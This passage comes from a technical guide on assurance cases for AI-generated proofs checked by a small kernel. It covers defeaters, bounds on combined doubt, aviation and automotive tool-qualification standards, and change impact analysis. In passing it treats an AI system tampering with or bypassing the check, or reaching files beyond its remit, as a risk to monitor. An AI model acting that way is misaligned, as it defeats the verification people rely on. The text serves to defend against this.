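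Neighbouring minutes resemble each other because one sunny afternoon affects hundreds of them, so it is more honest to count the evidence as 40 days than as 57,600 minutes. If the days are independent and typical of the season, 40 days without an excessive disturbance give 95% confidence only that fewer than about 7% of days have one, which is weak support for a claim that it never happens.

A monitor can make up for part of this. (Bloomfield and colleagues mention monitors as one response to a defeater that reveals a flaw in the system.) The controller can calculate w every minute and raise an alarm when it goes above 0.925. Until the first excessive disturbance, |x| is at most 2. If that disturbance is no greater than 1.5, |x| is then at most

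0.5 × 2 + 1.5 = 2.5,

so the alarm sounds while the room is still within the limit.

Next, the engineer asks a colleague to attack the argument, and the colleague comes back with three defeaters:

| Defeater | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The controller rounds its numbers, but the model doesn't | The calculated w includes every departure from exact halving, so the measurements already include rounding | Refuted |
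| The room could break the limit between two readings | The model has only one value per minute, so the proof can't exclude this | Sustained: the claim now covers only the readings |
| After a power cut, the room could start 5 degrees too cold | The error is back within the limit after three minutes | Accepted by the owner as a residual risk |

The finding in the last row takes a short calculation. Starting from 5, the bounds on |x| are

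5, 3.5, 2.75, 2.375,

and the error then stays within the limit, because "|x| is at most 2.5" is itself an invariant.

The measurements cover only the winter, so the engineer limits the context to that season. The top claim now reads: "In winter, at every reading except those in the first three minutes after a power cut, the room is at most 2.5 degrees too warm or too cold." This claim is narrower than the original, and the engineer could not have discovered the difference from the invariant proof alone.

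### Adding up the doubts

Suppose the assessor puts rough probabilities on the ways in which the argument could fail. Bypasses and tampering share a figure here, because both mean that an invalid result slipped past the check:

| Doubt | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| The specification is inadequate | 0.05 |
| The model doesn't cover the system | 0.03 |
| A bypass or tampering went unnoticed | 0.005 |
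| The checker accepted an invalid proof | 0.001 |

The probability that at least one of these doubts is true is at most the sum of their probabilities, 0.086. Suppose that in 1,000 such arguments, the specification is inadequate in 50, the model fails in 30, a bypass or tampering goes unnoticed in 5, and the checker is wrong in 1. At most 86 arguments are then faulty, and fewer if some have more than one fault. This limit holds even if the faults are not independent, which matters because an AI system that misunderstands the request may get both the specification and the model wrong.

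The true figure can't be below 0.05 either, since the specification alone accounts for that much. Full independence would give

1 − 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.995 × 0.999 ≈ 0.084,

so the assessor would gain almost nothing by assuming it.

The sum shows where more work would help:

| Improvement | Upper limit on the total doubt |
|---|---|
| None | 0.086 |
| A checker ten times as reliable | 0.0851 |
| Half the doubt about bypasses and tampering | 0.0835 |
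| Half the doubt about the model | 0.071 |
| Half the doubt about the specification | 0.061 |

Even a perfect checker would leave 0.085. An afternoon spent on examples of wrong results may therefore be worth more than another kernel.

Independence matters much more when two pieces of evidence support the same subclaim, as when two checkers verify one proof. If two AI models review specifications and each misses 5% of the inadequate ones, both may miss the same 5%. Tan cites evidence that errors were substantially correlated across more than 350 language models. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

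### Whether such numbers are only guesses

Nobody can measure the probability that a particular specification is inadequate, so it is fair to object that 0.05 is a guess, and that adding it to three other guesses gives a figure to four decimal places that nobody should believe. Research supports this objection. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports Graydon and Holloway's finding that proposed methods of calculating confidence can give implausible results.

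Bloomfield and Rushby expect their own method to avoid this criticism, according to the same paper. They assign probabilities only after people have judged the argument valid and sound, and they combine those probabilities conservatively. But they concede that the absolute values for higher-level claims have little significance, and recommend using them only for comparisons.

That concession seems right, and the assessor needs only comparisons here. These hold even if the guesses are fairly far off. Suppose the doubt about the checker is actually 0.01, ten times the guess, and the doubt about the specification is 0.025, half the guess. Making the checker ten times as reliable would then remove 0.009 from the total, while halving the doubt about the specification would remove 0.0125, so the specification still comes first. The order would change only if the guesses were further off, for example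 if the doubt about the checker were 0.02.

The assessor should therefore use the numbers to decide what to work on next, and should not tell the user that the controller is "91.4% safe". A low total doubt can't outweigh an open defeater. If somebody has seen a disturbance of 1.3, the earlier estimate of 0.03 for the doubt about the model no longer matters.

### How standards treat tools that may miss errors

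Regulators dealt with unreliable tools long before language models existed. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, assigns each program a level based on the harm a failure could cause, and lists the reviews, tests and other work for each level. Level A is for failures that could be catastrophic, and Level D is for minor ones. If a tool replaces, shortens or automates any of this work and nobody verifies its output, the tool needs *qualification*. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* quotes the standard's requirement that the tool provide confidence "at least equivalent to that of the processes" concerned.

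How much work qualification takes depends on the *tool qualification level* (TQL), and TQL-1 is the most demanding. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, gives these levels:

| What a faulty tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when its result also justifies leaving out other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

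A tool that could miss an error is TQL-5 at all four levels if it replaces only the check it automates. For example, suppose a prover shows that a Level A program never divides by zero. The prover is TQL-5 if the proof replaces only a manual search for such divisions, but TQL-4 if the team also drops some other tests because of the proof.

DO-330 describes the work for each level. TASKING's *DO-330 Software tool qualification considerations* explains that DO-330 also suits other safety-critical industries, whereas DO-333, on formal methods, is specific to aviation. DO-333 lets a team replace some reviews and tests with proofs, but the team must use a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, justify the soundness of the method and justify every assumption. Much of the evidence for the model and checker subclaims can therefore also help meet these requirements.

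ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, takes a slightly different route to a *tool confidence level* (TCL):

| Could a faulty tool introduce or miss a safety-related error? | Confidence that somebody would prevent or notice it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| No | Not relevant | TCL1 |
| Yes | High | TCL1 |
| Yes | Medium | TCL2 |
| Yes | Low | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. For TCL2 and TCL3, the evidence can come from experience with the tool, an assessment of how its makers developed it, tests of the tool, or development according to a safety standard.

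### Qualifying a small checker instead of the AI system

An AI system that writes proofs can make any kind of mistake, but a kernel that checks every proof will very probably detect it. Under ISO 26262, the AI system can therefore be rated TCL1. If nothing else would catch the kernel's own errors, the kernel is rated TCL3 and needs qualification. The result is much the same under DO-178C. The AI system needs no qualification for writing the proof because the checker verifies its output, but the checker itself needs qualification.

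That is a good exchange for the team because a checker is a much better candidate for qualification than a language model. A checker can consist of a few thousand lines of code that don't change from day to day, and its main requirement, to accept only valid proofs, fits in one sentence. The higher qualification levels start from the tool's requirements, and EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, observes that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of systems that learn from data.

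According to the same paper, which EASA wrote for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, AI-based tools may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". If nobody has checked an output in this way and safety depends on it, EASA expects the team to qualify the tool, more strictly where the risk is greater.

A kernel fully verifies a proof but does not check the specification, so if an AI system writes both, only the proof has been verified. In the table above, an AI system that writes Level A flight software is at TQL-1 unless the team verifies the code in some other way. A proof covers only what the specification mentions, but DO-178C requires more, such as that the team trace the code back to its requirements.

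The verification is hardly independent if the same AI system wrote the checker. DO-330 has a rule for tools that help to build other tools, which the Forum for Aeronautical Software (FAS) has explained in reply to an industry question. If the checker needs TQL-1 to TQL-4 and nobody verifies the code that the AI system wrote for it, the AI system must be qualified at the same level, because it could introduce errors into the checker. Tan reaches a compatible conclusion from logic, that it doesn't matter who wrote the checker if it has been proved sound, and that independent development is useful evidence if it hasn't. A regulator may still want more than the soundness proof.

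Rules written specifically for AI are on their way, but many are still proposals:

- In November 2025, EASA published a draft of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act.
- In June 2026, EASA (2026) opened a consultation on a new issue of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. The latter may include some conventional provers, because Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists "inference and deductive engines" under logic-based AI.
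- ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from a workshop on safety-critical software, points to the draft standard ISO 22440. One of its appendices is about classifying and qualifying AI tools.
- The same slides give the end of 2026 as the planned date for ED-324/ARP6983, an aviation standard for machine learning. In October, Tan still described it as a draft.

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA is moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation. Until those are final, a team should discuss how it divides work between the AI system and the checker with the regulator before building anything that depends on that division. EASA recommends early, non-binding technical talks to avoid late surprises.

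### When to re-open the argument

An assurance argument applies to particular versions of the system, the model and the tools. When something changes, the assessor doesn't have to start from nothing. Bhagat and Jingar (2013), in *Impact of DO-178C on Software Tool Qualification*, discuss how a team can reuse a tool that it has already qualified by means of *change impact analysis*, which means working out what earlier evidence a change affects. The five subclaims make this fairly easy:

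| Event | Subclaims to re-open | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the checker | Checker, proof | Run it on the saved proof and compare the statement again |
| New version of a library | Specification, proof | Look for changed definitions, then rebuild the proof |
| Changed model | Model, proof | Prove the specification again for the new model and repeat the transfer |
| Changed system, such as a new radiator | Model | Repeat the affected transfer proofs, tests and measurements |
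| Disturbance above the threshold | Model | Withdraw the claim until there is a proof with a larger bound |
| New purpose or user | Specification | Review the limit and the examples with the new user |
| New bug in the kernel | Checker | Treat the bug as a defeater |
| New AI model, or new permissions for the old one | Tampering | Check what it can reach before the next run |

A new AI model has no effect on proofs that the checker has already accepted, but it matters for later ones because a more capable agent may find a way to reach a file that the old one never touched.

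The argument should also name a person who watches for these events by following each tool's bug announcements, and who has the authority to withdraw the claim.

When the developers announce a kernel bug, the assessor attaches a doubt to the checker subclaim, noting that the bug may have let the proof through. The top claim is unsupported until that doubt is refuted. Sometimes the announcement is enough to refute it, because the bug involves a feature that the proof doesn't use. Otherwise, the assessor runs the repaired kernel on the saved proof. If the kernel accepts the proof, the doubt is refuted and the assessor reinstates the claim with the new version number. If the kernel rejects it, the assessor has to withdraw the claim and tell everyone who relied on it, even if the system has behaved as claimed so far.
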